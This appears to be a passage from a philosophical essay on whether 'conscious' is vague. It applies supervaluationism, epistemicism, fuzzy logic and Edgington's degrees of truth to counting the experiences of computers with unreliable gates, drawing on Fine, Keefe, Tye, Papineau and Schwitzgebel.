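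Michael Antony turns the intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He claims that to understand a vague concept, we must be able to imagine a series that runs from clear cases through borderline cases to clear non-cases as some feature gradually changes. For "bald", the feature is the amount of hair. He argues that "conscious" has no such feature. It can't be having a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. It can't be the number of active neurons either, because the concept of consciousness is neutral between theories of the mind, and someone who thinks the mind is immaterial has the same concept as everyone else.

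Simon doesn't think this works as it stands. Antony's official conditions are so weak that "conscious" could meet them, and the stronger version he seems to intend might imply that "bald" isn't vague. Simon therefore offers a different argument, which begins with the claim that every borderline case has some description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. The description can't include the word "borderline". In a room of adult European men, for example, a height of 5 feet 10 inches shows why someone is a borderline case of "tall".

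Simon then assumes that we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to conscious people but without any experience. If so, we can't work out from a physical description of a creature, just by understanding the words, that it has experience. We also can't work out that it is a borderline case, because a borderline case isn't determinately a zombie, and the description doesn't rule out that the creature determinately is one. So no physical description can show why anything is a borderline case of "conscious".

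Descriptions of experience don't seem to give us a borderline case either. When someone falls asleep, or listens to a sound fade until she is no longer sure she hears it, there might be an exact moment when her experience stops, even if neither she nor we can identify it. Simon finds no other description that works, and concludes that "conscious" has no borderline cases.

His argument applies to the machines discussed here. The examples he rejects include a series of brains whose neurons lie further and further apart, for which he cites Bostrom, and a message that has almost reached enough systems to count as globally broadcast. He would presumably say the test machine's error rate can explain why it is a borderline case of "implements" but not why it is a borderline case of "conscious".

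### What follows if the concept is sharp

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, common versions of physicalism, functionalism and dualism are false, because they link experience to complex physical or functional properties that have blurred boundaries. But he leaves open whether the concept is correct. According to Schwitzgebel, Antony suggests that we might replace it with a graded one as we learn more, as happened with the concept of life.

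Simon thinks materialists have a problem if "conscious" is exact. If the leading theories define consciousness in vague terms, they can be only approximately right. Materialists would also have to explain why the word picks out one exact physical property when countless others are almost identical to it. He makes a possible exception for Russellian monism, the view that matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe and that explains consciousness. If we understood that inner nature, we might find borderline cases after all.

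In *Orthodox Property Dualism + the Linguistic Theory of Vagueness = Panpsychism*, Goff (2014) argues that property dualists should conclude that the word "conscious" isn't vague if they accept a popular theory on which vagueness is a matter of language. Property dualists think experience is a non-physical property that arises from physical states according to basic laws of nature. On the linguistic theory, "tall" is vague because nobody has decided whether it means at least 6 feet, at least 6 feet 1 inch, or something else. Each of these exact meanings is a precisification of the word. Property dualists usually rely on the claim that having the concept of experience is enough to know what experience is. If that claim is true and "conscious" is vague, Goff says, they should be able to find precisifications of the word just by thinking about it, and they can't.

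Goff then imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt one particle at a time. If there are no borderline cases and the salt isn't conscious, a tiny change to a single particle must have ended her experience. A basic law of nature would then have to specify exactly which arrangements of particles are conscious. He thinks such a law would be so arbitrary that dualists should instead accept that the salt is conscious.

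This matters here because a computationalist can be a dualist. Chalmers, for example, thinks that laws of nature connect a system's organisation to its experience. Goff's argument would force someone with that view to accept either that such a law contains an exact error rate or that a machine with random gates feels pain. Fractional experience would let them avoid both conclusions, since a law could make the amount of experience rise smoothly with the reliability of the gates. Physicalists can avoid both more easily, by denying that the concept of experience tells us what experience is. Goff accepts that his argument doesn't then show that the concept is sharp.

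### Michael Tye's change of mind

Michael Tye has defended both sides of the question of whether consciousness can be vague. In 1996 he suggested that a tone fading into silence could be a borderline case of conscious hearing, and Schwitzgebel recalls in a 2021 blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, that Tye used to think consciousness was vague. In his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye says the listener is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence.

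The book is about a paradox. If consciousness depends on physical states such as broadcasting, it must be vague, because those states are. But Tye now thinks it can't be vague, because we cannot conceive of a borderline case. He proposes that the basic particles of matter already have a simple property he calls consciousness*, which has no content and no borderline cases. On this view, a person is conscious because the consciousness* of her particles transfers to some of her mental representations, those "poised" to guide action and thought. This doesn't happen in rocks, which have no such representations.

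The philosopher David Papineau argued in a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that this doesn't solve the problem. Tye objects that other theories would have to draw an arbitrary line between the physical arrangements that produce consciousness and those that don't. But Tye admits that whether a representation is poised can be vague, so it would be just as arbitrary for consciousness* to transfer in one borderline case and not in another.

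Schwitzgebel reads Tye slightly differently, as holding that consciousness* is always sharp but that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right kind of mental organisation, and therefore whether it is conscious. If this reading is right, the test machine is a borderline case after all, and Tye has added a new basic property to nature without avoiding the result that troubled him.

Other representationalists share Tye's difficulty. Perkins and Bayne argue in *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness* that anyone who closely connects perceptual experience with representation must give up either the attractive claim that representation is vague or the equally attractive claim that consciousness is precise.

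### Whether we should be able to imagine it

Schwitzgebel shares the intuition but thinks it comes from an impossible demand. Before we accept that a snail might be a borderline case, we want to imagine what its state is like. But if the snail is a borderline case, there isn't determinately anything its state is like, so whatever we imagine is the wrong state. He compares this to refusing to accept that a shade is only sort of green unless it matches a sample of definite green. A borderline experience isn't contradictory in the way a four-sided triangle is. A schoolchild can't picture the square root of −1 as a number of sheep, yet physicists use such numbers in quantum mechanics.

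Papineau's review distinguishes two ways of thinking about a borderline experience. We can try to imagine it from the inside by putting ourselves into a similar state, but the attempt will be at best a borderline success. We can also think about it from the outside, for instance as a representation that only partly guides what an animal does, and this isn't especially difficult. Papineau suspects that thinking about it from the outside seems inadequate because we still half believe in a non-physical inner light. Similarly, many people in the nineteenth century thought that a vital force made things alive, so that everything was either alive or not, but we now readily count viruses as borderline cases.

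Tye rejects this comparison. He says that changing our concept of consciousness in the same way would mean that experience had never existed, which seems absurd. Papineau replies that we would be giving up only a false belief about experience. Papineau seems right, since people who stopped believing in a vital force didn't conclude that nothing was alive.

Schwitzgebel's reply undermines the appeal to imagination. We would be unable to imagine what a borderline experience is like whether or not there were any, so our failure is not evidence either way. His case for borderline experiences rests instead on the gradual nature of whatever experience depends on.

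The reply is less effective against Simon, who wants a description of a borderline case rather than an intuitive sense of one. Schwitzgebel answers that we may only partly grasp our concept of consciousness. People in 1500 understood gold and life poorly but could still refer to both. They might have wrongly thought that lead shades into gold and that everything is either alive or not.

The disagreement is over whether anyone who understands a word must be able to see why its borderline cases are borderline. Suppose "conscious" refers to running a certain kind of program. Some machines are borderline cases of running it, so they would be borderline cases of being conscious, even though nobody could discover this by reflecting on the word. Simon considers a similar suggestion, that experience is a brain oscillation of roughly 40 cycles per second. He objects that the norms for using "conscious"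 wouldn't then explain why a particular case was borderline. But a computationalist can accept this and say that facts about computation explain why the case is borderline. Simon also says that a word can be indeterminate without being vague in his sense, so even if his account of vagueness is correct, it may not follow that there is a fact about whether the test machine has experience.

Another objection is that if experience had borderline cases, some definite cases would be closer to the border than others. A man with a little more hair than a borderline bald man is closer to the border than someone with a full head of hair, but no definite experience seems closer to being unconscious than any other. Schwitzgebel replies that a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle, yet cars and bicycles are both simply vehicles, and neither is nearer the border. A better reply is that,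 of two clearly conscious computers, the one with less reliable gates is closer to the border, although neither computer's subject could feel the difference.

### A blurred scale or an unsettled word

The indeterminacy discussed so far comes from a gradual scale with no natural cut-off. Indeterminacy can also arise without such a scale, when nothing settles which of several properties a word refers to. Papineau's example, which Schwitzgebel quotes, is an Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word applied to the new product if it referred to anything with the right appearance and use, but not if it referred to a substance with a certain chemistry. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, so there was probably no right answer.

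Papineau argued in 2003 that it is indeterminate which property "conscious" refers to. He is a physicalist and thinks that being in pain simply is having a certain physical property. But a human in pain has both a certain kind of brain activity and a certain functional organisation, and it may be indeterminate which of these "pain" refers to. We would notice only if we met something with one and not the other, such as a silicon duplicate of a person.

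Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion about animals, even though he denies that consciousness comes in degrees. We can report the states we call conscious in ourselves, reflect on them, and have thoughts about them. Other animals have some of these abilities in a basic form, and he thinks our concept of consciousness doesn't settle whether that is enough for their states to be conscious. Schwitzgebel lists Jonathan Birch among those with a view like Papineau's. Birch has written about what this view means for the moral status of animals.

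Schwitzgebel is less sure that the meaning of "conscious" is unsettled. He thinks all clear experiences share an obvious property and hopes that the word refers to it. If the word could instead refer to any of several properties, his argument still works as long as each has borderline cases.

The test machine's indeterminacy comes from a gradual scale. We have assumed that running the right program suffices for experience, so a machine with perfect gates is conscious whatever it is made of. If we drop that assumption, both kinds of indeterminacy may be present:

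| | If "conscious" refers to running the program | If "conscious" refers to a kind of brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Human in pain | Conscious | Conscious |
| Machine with perfect gates | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Test machine | Borderline | Not conscious |
| Machine with random gates | Not conscious | Not conscious |

If nothing settles which column is correct, even the machine with perfect gates is indeterminate, and improving its parts can't change that. The test machine is indeterminate both for that reason and because its gates are unreliable. The machine with random gates isn't conscious under either meaning.

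Even for a computationalist, "implements" may be unsettled in a similar way, because nothing determines which measure of reliability it depends on. In an ordinary computer, errors are so rare that every measure is close to 1 and we don't need to choose. But if the test machine's 0.4 is an average over its gates, its chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error is about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. The machine is then a borderline case if we use the average, but it hardly implements the program at all if we use the chance of an error-free run. To make "implements" exact, we would have to choose a measure as well as a cut-off.

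## Supervaluationism and the count of experiences

We could make the word "implements" exact in many ways, and ordinary usage doesn't favour any one of them. Supervaluationism is a theory about which sentences are still true when a word is vague in this way. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) is the classic statement of the theory, and Rosanna Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) defends it at length. Someone who accepts both supervaluationism and the indeterminacy reading can draw definite conclusions about how many experiences several machines have in total, and those conclusions conflict with the fractional reading.

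### Truth on every precisification

Fine treats vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning. He illustrates this with an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers greater than 15, does not apply to numbers less than 13, and is undecided for 13, 14 and 15. Deciding that 14 is nice would partly fill the gap, adding to the word's meaning without changing it, whereas deciding that 5 is nice would change it. An admissible precisification has to leave the clear cases as they were.

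On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. *Supervaluationism, Indirect Speech Reports and Demonstratives* (Keefe 2008) gives the example "Bob is tall". If Bob is 6 feet 8 inches, he is tall on any sensible cut-off, so the sentence is true. If he is 5 feet 10 inches, he is tall on some cut-offs and not on others, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

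Each precisification can be a threshold that the test machine's degree of implementation must reach for it to have an experience. The machine's degree is 0.4, so it has an experience if the threshold is 0.35 and none if it is 0.45. If both thresholds are admissible, "the test machine has an experience" is neither true nor false.

"The test machine has an experience or it doesn't" is true, however, because on each threshold one half or the other is true. So "A or B" can be true when neither half is. Fine compares this to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means the side of the river and false if it means the place that keeps money. But "either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings.

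### Links between borderline sentences

Fine argues against a simpler theory, which gives borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", and works out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" must be indefinite too, since it only repeats the first sentence. But "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because pink and red exclude each other. Joining two indefinite sentences with "and" can therefore make either an indefinite sentence or a false one, so the values of the parts don't determine the value of the whole.

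Precisifications explain the difference. We can draw the line between pink and red on either side of the blob, but no line makes the blob both colours. Fine calls this kind of logical link between borderline sentences a penumbral connection, and every admissible precisification must preserve it. In another of his examples, several pretenders to a throne are each a borderline case of the rightful monarch. There is no fact about whether any particular one is, but it is false that they all are.

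"Implements" has penumbral connections too. If two machines have exactly the same causal organisation, either both implement the program or neither does, just as when two men have exactly the same hair, either both are bald or neither is. If one machine has a higher degree of implementation than another, it implements the program whenever the other does.

### Counting two machines, then three

Suppose we build a second test machine, physically identical to the first, and run the two in step. Each implements the mind to degree 0.4. If the threshold is 0.4 or lower, both have an experience, and if it is higher, neither does. It is therefore true that there are either zero or two experiences, although there is no fact about which. "There is exactly one experience" is false on every precisification, so it is false under supervaluationism.

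The figure of two relies on Duplication, Bostrom's view that identical brains have separate experiences. On Unification, the count would be zero or one.

On the fractional reading, the two machines determinately have 0.8 of an experience between them. The conflict is clearer if we raise each machine's degree to 0.5, since together they would then produce as much pain as one fully working machine. For a supervaluationist who uses thresholds, the total is definitely not that amount, because the pain is either that of two full subjects or none at all.

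The supervaluationist's answer also differs from the one we would get by treating 0.4 as each machine's separate chance of having an experience. With two independent chances of 0.4, exactly one experience would be the likeliest outcome, at a probability of 0.48. (In fuzzy logic, which gives sentences degrees of truth, "exactly one" is partly true.)

If our concept of a mind already requires whole numbers, Bostrom's fractional counting is not an admissible precisification of it, because counting 0.8 of an experience breaks a penumbral connection and gives us a new concept. If it doesn't, fractional counting is admissible, and "zero or two" is no longer true on all admissible precisifications. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that if our concept of consciousness does require determinate whole numbers of subjects, it needs repair.

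Three machines with degrees of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 allow more possibilities:

| Threshold | Machines with an experience | Number of experiences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or lower | All three | 3 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 2 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 0.7 only | 1 |
| Above 0.7 | None | 0 |

If thresholds in every row are admissible, there is no fact about which of these four numbers is right. The three yes-or-no questions have only four possible combinations of answers, rather than eight, because a machine can't have an experience if a better implementation lacks it. The fractional reading gives a total of 1.5, which isn't in the table.

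The list gets shorter if fewer thresholds are admissible. If they run only from 0.35 to 0.65, the 0.7 machine definitely has an experience, the 0.3 machine definitely has none, and the total is one or two. The fractional total is still 1.5, which includes 0.3 of an experience from a machine that definitely has none on these thresholds.

We have so far assumed a single measure of implementation. If nothing settles which measure is correct, two measures might rank the same pair of machines in opposite orders, and combinations missing from the table could become possible. The two test machines are identical, so they score the same on every measure and still have either zero experiences or two.

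### A threshold in no particular place

Supervaluationists have to accept that there is a sharp threshold. In the series of computers whose error rates rise by one part in a million at each step, every precisification has a step at which the experience ends. It is therefore true that some step ends the experience, although it isn't true of any particular step that it does. This is uncomfortable, since the main reason to accept borderline cases was to avoid a sharp threshold.

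Supervaluationists therefore also reject Bostrom's fourth premise, that there is no exact reliability at which the whole experience vanishes. They can instead accept the weaker claim that no reliability is determinately the one at which it vanishes. But that claim doesn't rule out a sudden loss on each precisification, so it doesn't imply that there are fractional experiences.

Fine replies that the existence of such a step doesn't make a word precise, just as the truth of "Herbert is bald or he isn't" doesn't make Herbert a clear case. He suggests two reasons people resist the idea. One is that any particular step seems arbitrary, but arbitrariness has nothing to do with vagueness as such, since some straw has to be the one that breaks the camel's back. The other is that the step shifts from one precisification to another, so no single step makes the sentence true.

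Keefe defends supervaluationism in a similar way in her book, arguing that "some step does it" can be true even if it is not true of any particular step. In *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, Weatherson (2003) wishes she had discussed whether the problem is worse for words about experience.

Suppose, as Papineau argued, that nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to a functional organisation or to a kind of brain activity. A room contains a computer running the program for pain, and a piece of living brain tissue with the right activity but the wrong organisation. On either meaning, exactly one of them is in pain. So it is true that something in the room is in pain, but there is no fact about whether it is the computer or the tissue. A similar result about baldness would be odd but harmless. This one seems worse, because it is much harder to understand how there could definitely be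 a pain when there is no fact about who feels it.

Machines on a single scale don't raise this difficulty. If each threshold for having an experience is met by at least one machine, the machine with the highest degree meets them all.

### Reasoning by cases

The theory also raises a logical problem. If truth is truth on every precisification, then whatever is true is determinately true. "The machine is in pain" therefore entails "the machine is determinately in pain", and "the machine is not in pain" entails "the machine is determinately not in pain". Since the machine is either in pain or not, it seems to follow that it is either determinately in pain or determinately not in pain, and so isn't a borderline case.

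Supervaluationists must say that reasoning by cases fails here. *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (Williamson 2018) extends work by Delia Graff Fara, who showed that this rule and several others can fail even in languages without a word such as "determinately". Keefe proposes weaker rules in their place, but Weatherson points out that they are too weak to prove "if p, then p". This is awkward for a theory that Fine recommends partly because it preserves classical logic. The counts of experiences don't depend on the disputed rules, since we can get them by checking each threshold directly.

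### Which thresholds are admissible

Suppose the admissible thresholds run from exactly 0.2 to exactly 0.6. This range replaces one arbitrary line with two. A machine at 0.6 definitely has an experience, while one at 0.5999 is a borderline case. The second line is at 0.2, below which machines definitely have no experience.

It is more natural to think that some machines are borderline cases of being borderline. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline bald man, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case. This is called higher-order vagueness, and Fine deals with it by adding levels. If it is vague which precisifications are admissible, there are several admissible sets of precisifications, and if that is vague too, there are several admissible sets of sets. He sees no natural place to stop adding levels, though he admits that we have no clear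 intuitions after the second or third.

Keefe says "admissible" is itself vague, and applies the theory to that word too. Weatherson objects that however we make "admissible" exact, there will be exactly one set of admissible precisifications. By Keefe's own standard, it is then true that there is exactly one such set, and the sharp boundaries return. He adds that a sentence's truth depends on whether the precisifications are admissible, so the vagueness of the word "admissible" looks irrelevant. Both objections seem good, and adding more levels doesn't obviously answer them.

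The problem affects some counts more than others. For two identical machines, "exactly one" is false no matter where the range of admissible thresholds begins and ends. For the three machines, if it is vague whether a threshold of 0.25 is admissible, it may also be vague whether three is a possible count.

Fine has since proposed a different theory, on which vagueness concerns how a word applies across a range of cases, not to a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* discusses his 2020 version as a challenge to the logical possibility of a borderline case. If Fine is right, something may be indeterminate about the series of computers as a whole, but we can't call the test machine a borderline case on its own.

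### Can words settle whether someone suffers?

Supervaluationism, as Fine first presented it, is a theory about language. But whether someone is suffering doesn't seem to depend on what anyone means by "suffering". If the test machine is in pain, agreeing on a threshold of 0.45 wouldn't relieve that pain.

Fine recognises the limits of his theory when he discusses someone who presses a hand against their eyes and "sees stars". If "I see many stars" vaguely describes a precise experience, he thinks it must be true that the person either sees many stars or doesn't. But if the experience itself is vague, he thinks this claim should fail. Likewise, if the indeterminacy is in the two test machines' experiences and not in our words, we can't be sure that there are either zero or two experiences, though there presumably still can't be exactly one, because the machines are identical.

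A computationalist can reply that only our words are vague. If being in pain simply is running a certain program well enough, then a description of how reliably every gate works leaves nothing out, and the only vagueness is in the phrase "well enough". Choosing a threshold doesn't change what happens in the machine, just as redefining "bald" doesn't change how much hair anyone has. How to treat a machine that is in pain on some thresholds and not on others is then a question for ethics.

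Schwitzgebel helps explain in a footnote why a choice of words could matter so little. He imagines a series of properties that differ only slightly, for example in how large a workspace they require, and supposes that exactly one of them is consciousness. Either something important changes at that property's boundary, which the evidence doesn't support, or nothing does, and we have no reason to care about that property more than its neighbours. Supervaluationists can accept the second option, but it is unsettling because we usually think the moral difference between severe pain and no pain is enormous, and here the difference between neighbouring thresholds is trivial.

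A dualist such as Chalmers can't give this reply. If a law of nature connects organisation to experience, choosing a meaning for "implements" doesn't settle how that law applies to the test machine.

### One unknown threshold

Epistemicists can accept the same table of possible counts, but they think one row is correct and we don't know which. On their view, there is a single exact threshold, and the two test machines either both have a whole experience or both have none. Because there is a fact to be uncertain about, ordinary probability applies.

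Suppose someone thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She should then have credence 0.4 that both test machines have an experience, 0.6 that neither does, and 0 that exactly one does. The expected number of experiences is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. For the three machines, the probabilities of three, two, one and no experiences are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the expected number is 1.5.

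These equal the fractional totals but mean something different. On the fractional reading, the two test machines together have 0.8 of an experience. For the epistemicist, 0.8 is an average over possibilities, none of which contains a fraction of an experience. The match depends on treating all thresholds as equally likely. Someone who is sure the threshold is above 0.5 should expect no experience from the two test machines, although the fractional total would still be 0.8.

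Weatherson reports Keefe's objection that epistemicists can't explain how words get such exact boundaries, and replies that supervaluationists can't explain how words get their particular inexact boundaries either. Keefe also asks why nobody looks for the exact boundary of "tall" or has beliefs about where it is. The inability to find it doesn't fully explain this, because people sometimes attempt the impossible, as Hobbes did when he tried to square the circle.

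Keefe's second objection is weaker when applied to experience, because researchers do try to find out which animals are conscious and form beliefs about it. But epistemicists have to accept that one machine could be in severe pain while another, whose gates differ in reliability by only one part in a million, feels nothing.

Epistemicists could also accept fractions above an exact line, as Bostrom notes. Suppose the amount of experience equals the degree of implementation for every machine above the line. The two test machines then have 0.8 of an experience together if the line is below 0.4, and none if it is higher. But a line at, say, 0.3 would bring back a sudden drop, from about 0.3 of an experience to nothing. The combination works best if the line is at pure chance, where the amount has already fallen to zero, but then we would know where the line is.

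## Degrees of truth and amounts of experience

Supervaluationists and epistemicists can count experiences without using fractions, and so can people who think that truth comes in degrees. On the degree view, "the test machine has an experience" may be 0.4 true. This claim differs from the similar-sounding fractional reading, on which the machine has 0.4 of an experience, and the two can't both be right about the same machine.

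### Partly true or partly there

If a jug holds 0.4 of a litre, it is completely true that it holds 0.4 of a litre and completely false that it holds a litre. Now suppose "he is tall" is 0.4 true of a man of middling height. There is still a whole man, rather than 0.4 of a tall man, and the word "tall" fits him to degree 0.4.

The two claims make different sentences about the test machine true. The table uses the standard rule that a denial's degree of truth is 1 minus that of the statement it denies.

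| Sentence | If it is 0.4 true that there is an experience | If there is 0.4 of an experience |
|---|---|---|
| There is one whole experience | 0.4 | 0 |
| There is some experience | 0.4 | 1 |
| There is no experience | 0.6 | 0 |
| There is exactly 0.4 of an experience | 0 | 1 |

Someone who thinks "there is an experience" is only 0.4 true should say that "there is no experience" is truer. She accepts a form of the indeterminacy reading, because she thinks neither sentence is completely true.

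The degree of truth need not equal the machine's degree of implementation. Suppose machines with a degree of implementation below 0.35 clearly lack experience, machines above 0.65 clearly have it, and the degree of truth rises in a straight line in between. The test machine's degree of implementation is 0.4, so the claim that it has an experience would be true only to a degree of about 0.17. Under the simplest rule, which sets the two degrees equal, the claim would be true to a degree of 0.4.

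### Three theories of degrees

In fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of truth of its parts. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives the most common rules. "A and B" is as true as the less true of A and B, and "A or B" is as true as the truer one. "If A, then B" is completely true unless B is less true than A, in which case its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between them.

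These rules offer an answer to the puzzle about the series of unreliable computers. Suppose the degree of truth of "this machine has an experience" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the 500,000 steps. Each claim that "if this machine has an experience, so does the next" is then 0.999998 true. We accept each claim because it is so nearly true, but the shortfalls add up, so the full chain of reasoning takes us from a truth to a falsehood.

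The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, a leading defender of degrees of truth, builds this idea into his definition of vagueness. Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith* that, for Smith, "bald" is vague because whenever two people have very similar hair, "he is bald" has a very similar degree of truth for both. A sharp threshold would break this rule. If Smith is right, we can agree with Bostrom that experience doesn't vanish at an exact point but need not accept that it comes in fractions, because the claim that there is a whole experience gradually becomes less true along the series.

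Dorothy Edgington also assigns degrees to borderline sentences, but hers follow the laws of probability. They measure how close a sentence is to being clearly true, not how likely it is to be true. To find the degree of "A and B", she multiplies the degree of A by the degree B would have if we decided to count A as true. In her example, one ball is clearly red and 0.5 small, and another is 0.5 red and 0.5 small. In fuzzy logic, "it is red and small" is 0.5 true of both, even though the first ball fits the description better. Edgington's rule gives 0.5 for the first ball and 0.25 for the second, since counting a ball as red doesn't change the degree to which it is small.

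In the 1970s, Hans Kamp and David Lewis suggested a third approach, measuring the precisifications that supervaluationists use. Something is tall to degree 0.4 if it is tall on 40% of the admissible ways of making "tall" exact. If the thresholds for having an experience are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the test machine meets 40% of them. But there are infinitely many thresholds, so "40% of them" only has a meaning once we assign weights, and ordinary usage doesn't determine the weights. Someone who gives more weight to thresholds near 0.5 will get a different number.

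Keefe says these weights only measure how many precisifications make a sentence true, and are not degrees of truth. They aren't the epistemicist's probabilities either, because there is no single correct threshold.

### Two identical machines

We can test the three theories on the two identical machines, which I will call A and B in the calculation below.

If "machine A has an experience" and "machine B has an experience" are each 0.4 true, then in fuzzy logic "B has no experience" is 0.6 true, and "A has an experience and B has none" is 0.4 true. "B has an experience and A has none" is also 0.4 true. "Exactly one machine has an experience" is therefore 0.4 true, as is "both machines have an experience".

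Under Edgington's rule, we first count A as having an experience. B is physically identical, so we have to count B as having one too, and the degree of "B has none" drops from 0.6 to 0. The degree of "A has an experience and B has none" is therefore 0.4 × 0 = 0, and "exactly one of them has an experience" also gets 0.

Weighted precisifications give the same result because, as in the supervaluationist count, each threshold either includes both machines or excludes both. This depends on ruling out any precisification that separates identical machines. If each machine could have its own threshold, and we weighted the two thresholds independently, "exactly one" would have a value of 0.48.

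| Claim about the two machines | Fuzzy logic | Edgington's degrees, or weighted precisifications |
|---|---|---|
| Both have an experience | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exactly one does | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neither does | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Either both do or neither does | 0.6 | 1 |

The fuzzy result is hard to accept, since nothing about the machines could make only one of them conscious. It also fits badly with the fuzzy rule for "if". Under that rule, "If A has an experience, so does B" is completely true, and so is the reverse, yet "Exactly one of them has an experience" is 0.4 true.

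A fuzzy logician could instead use a rule for "and" from Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. This correctly gives 0 for "A has an experience and B has none", but it also gives 0 for "both have an experience", which ought to be as true as "A has an experience". No rule of this kind can get both right. It would have to make "A does and B does" 0.4 true and "A does and B doesn't" completely false, even though "B doesn't" is truer than "B does". Making one part of a sentence truer would then make the whole sentence less true.

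Fuzzy logicians might instead accept the odd result. In experiments, some people agree that a circle a medium distance from a square both is and isn't near it, so perhaps contradictions about borderline cases aren't completely false. But those people were describing one circle, and it is much stranger to say that two things may differ when they are exactly alike.

Fuzzy logic has an advantage in the long series of computers. Supervaluationists must say it is completely true that some single step ends the experience, while in fuzzy logic that claim is only 0.5 true. Edgington must also say it is completely true, because she gives the claim that any particular step ends the experience a degree of 0.000002, and over 500,000 steps these degrees add up to 1. But her theory is better for counting experiences.

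Her degrees also let us average the possible counts, which gives 0.8, the same result as the epistemicist's probabilities. We can't average the fuzzy degrees this way, because the degrees for two, one and no experiences add up to 1.4 rather than 1.

### How confident should we be?

Someone who knows everything about the test machine's gates may still hesitate over whether it feels anything. Smith thinks that person's credence in the sentence "the machine feels something" should equal the sentence's expected truth value. This is the average of its degrees of truth in the situations the person thinks possible, weighted by how likely they think each situation is.

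Suppose a technician doesn't know which of two batches a machine's gates came from. With gates from one batch, it would be 0.2 true that the machine has an experience, and with gates from the other, it would be 0.6 true. If she thinks the batches are equally likely, her credence should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If she knows she is looking at the test machine, there is only one situation to consider, and her credence should again be 0.4.

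Smith's rule gives a credence of 0.4 that the test machine has an experience only if the sentence "it has an experience" is 0.4 true. A degree of implementation of 0.4 isn't enough. On the fractional reading, the credence should be 1 that there is some experience and 0 that there is a whole one. On Keefe's version of supervaluationism, the sentence has no truth value for the rule to average. An epistemicist can reach 0.4 only by being unsure where the threshold for having an experience lies.

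The technician also has to be certain that running the right program is enough for experience. If her credence in that is only 0.5, and she thinks the machine otherwise feels nothing, Smith's rule gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Smith wants a single number because he thinks a degree of belief is how strongly a person tends to act as if something were true. If a dog barks at you, you can't both back away slowly and run away screaming. You will do only one thing, whether you hesitate because "dangerous" is vague or because you know little about the dog.

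Keefe objects that Smith's rule bases a person's credence on a fact about the world when it should reflect a fact about the believer. Suppose Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob is slightly more willing to call him tall. Bob seems to have the higher credence that Tek is tall, but on Smith's rule both must have a credence equal to the degree to which it is true. Smith could reply that he is describing an ideal believer. Even so, two people could know every fact about the test machine's gates and disagree about how close it comes to having an experience, and they couldn't use his rule to settle the disagreement.

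She also doubts that borderline cases produce a steady tendency to act. In an example she adapts from Edgington, someone who wants coffee may have no desire for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, and may not want it more as it gets closer to being coffee. Betting doesn't help measure beliefs about such cases either. Smith says we shouldn't bet on a borderline case, because nothing would settle the bet. He also describes a bet that pays out in proportion to how true the sentence is, but Keefe points out that in practice nobody could settle that one either.

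A single number can also leave out something that matters to a decision. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues that two rational people with the same preferences and the same combined credence can make different decisions. For example, a sealed box might contain either a machine with perfect gates or one with random gates, with a 0.4 chance that the gates are perfect. Smith's rule gives a credence of 0.4 for both this box and the test machine. But it might be worth paying an engineer to look inside the box, whereas she could tell us nothing new about the test machine.

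Combining Smith's rule with fuzzy logic creates the same problem for credences about the identical machines. Someone who knows all the facts about the two machines should have credence 0.4 that both have an experience, 0.4 that exactly one does and 0.6 that neither does. These credences sum to 1.4, but Smith accepts that credences needn't obey the laws of probability in cases of vagueness. Using Edgington's degrees in Smith's rule would avoid the problem, because her degrees obey those laws and so do averages of them.

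### Between one subject and 201

The two readings contradict each other about the test machine, but both could be true of some other systems, because the number of subjects could be both intermediate and indeterminate. If no fact determines whether the amount of experience depends on the average reliability of the gates or on the chance of a faultless run, a machine might definitely have some fraction of an experience even though there is no fact about which fraction.

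Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe several ways to represent in-between cases. A number between 0 and 1 could give the fraction of a subject, or it could show how close an indeterminate case is to being a clear one. They suggest 0.9 for a case that is much closer to one subject than to none. If a single number seems too precise, we could use the whole interval between 0 and 1, or the set {0, 1}, which means that the case is indeterminate between no subject and one. Unlike the number 0.8, the set {0, 2} shows that the pair of test machines can't have exactly one experience between them.

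Some cases may need a vector, a list of several numbers. Suppose a machine has slightly unreliable gates and broadcasts information to only 85% of its processes. We could score its reliability and broadcasting separately, without having to weigh one against the other.

Their most elaborate example is an AI system made up of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processors. If the parts are connected closely enough, the whole system may be a single subject with many bodies. If the connections are sparse, there may be 201 subjects, or 200 if the orbiter isn't conscious. Between these extremes is a nearly continuous range of systems, and in some of them the number of subjects may be indeterminate or intermediate between 1 and 201.

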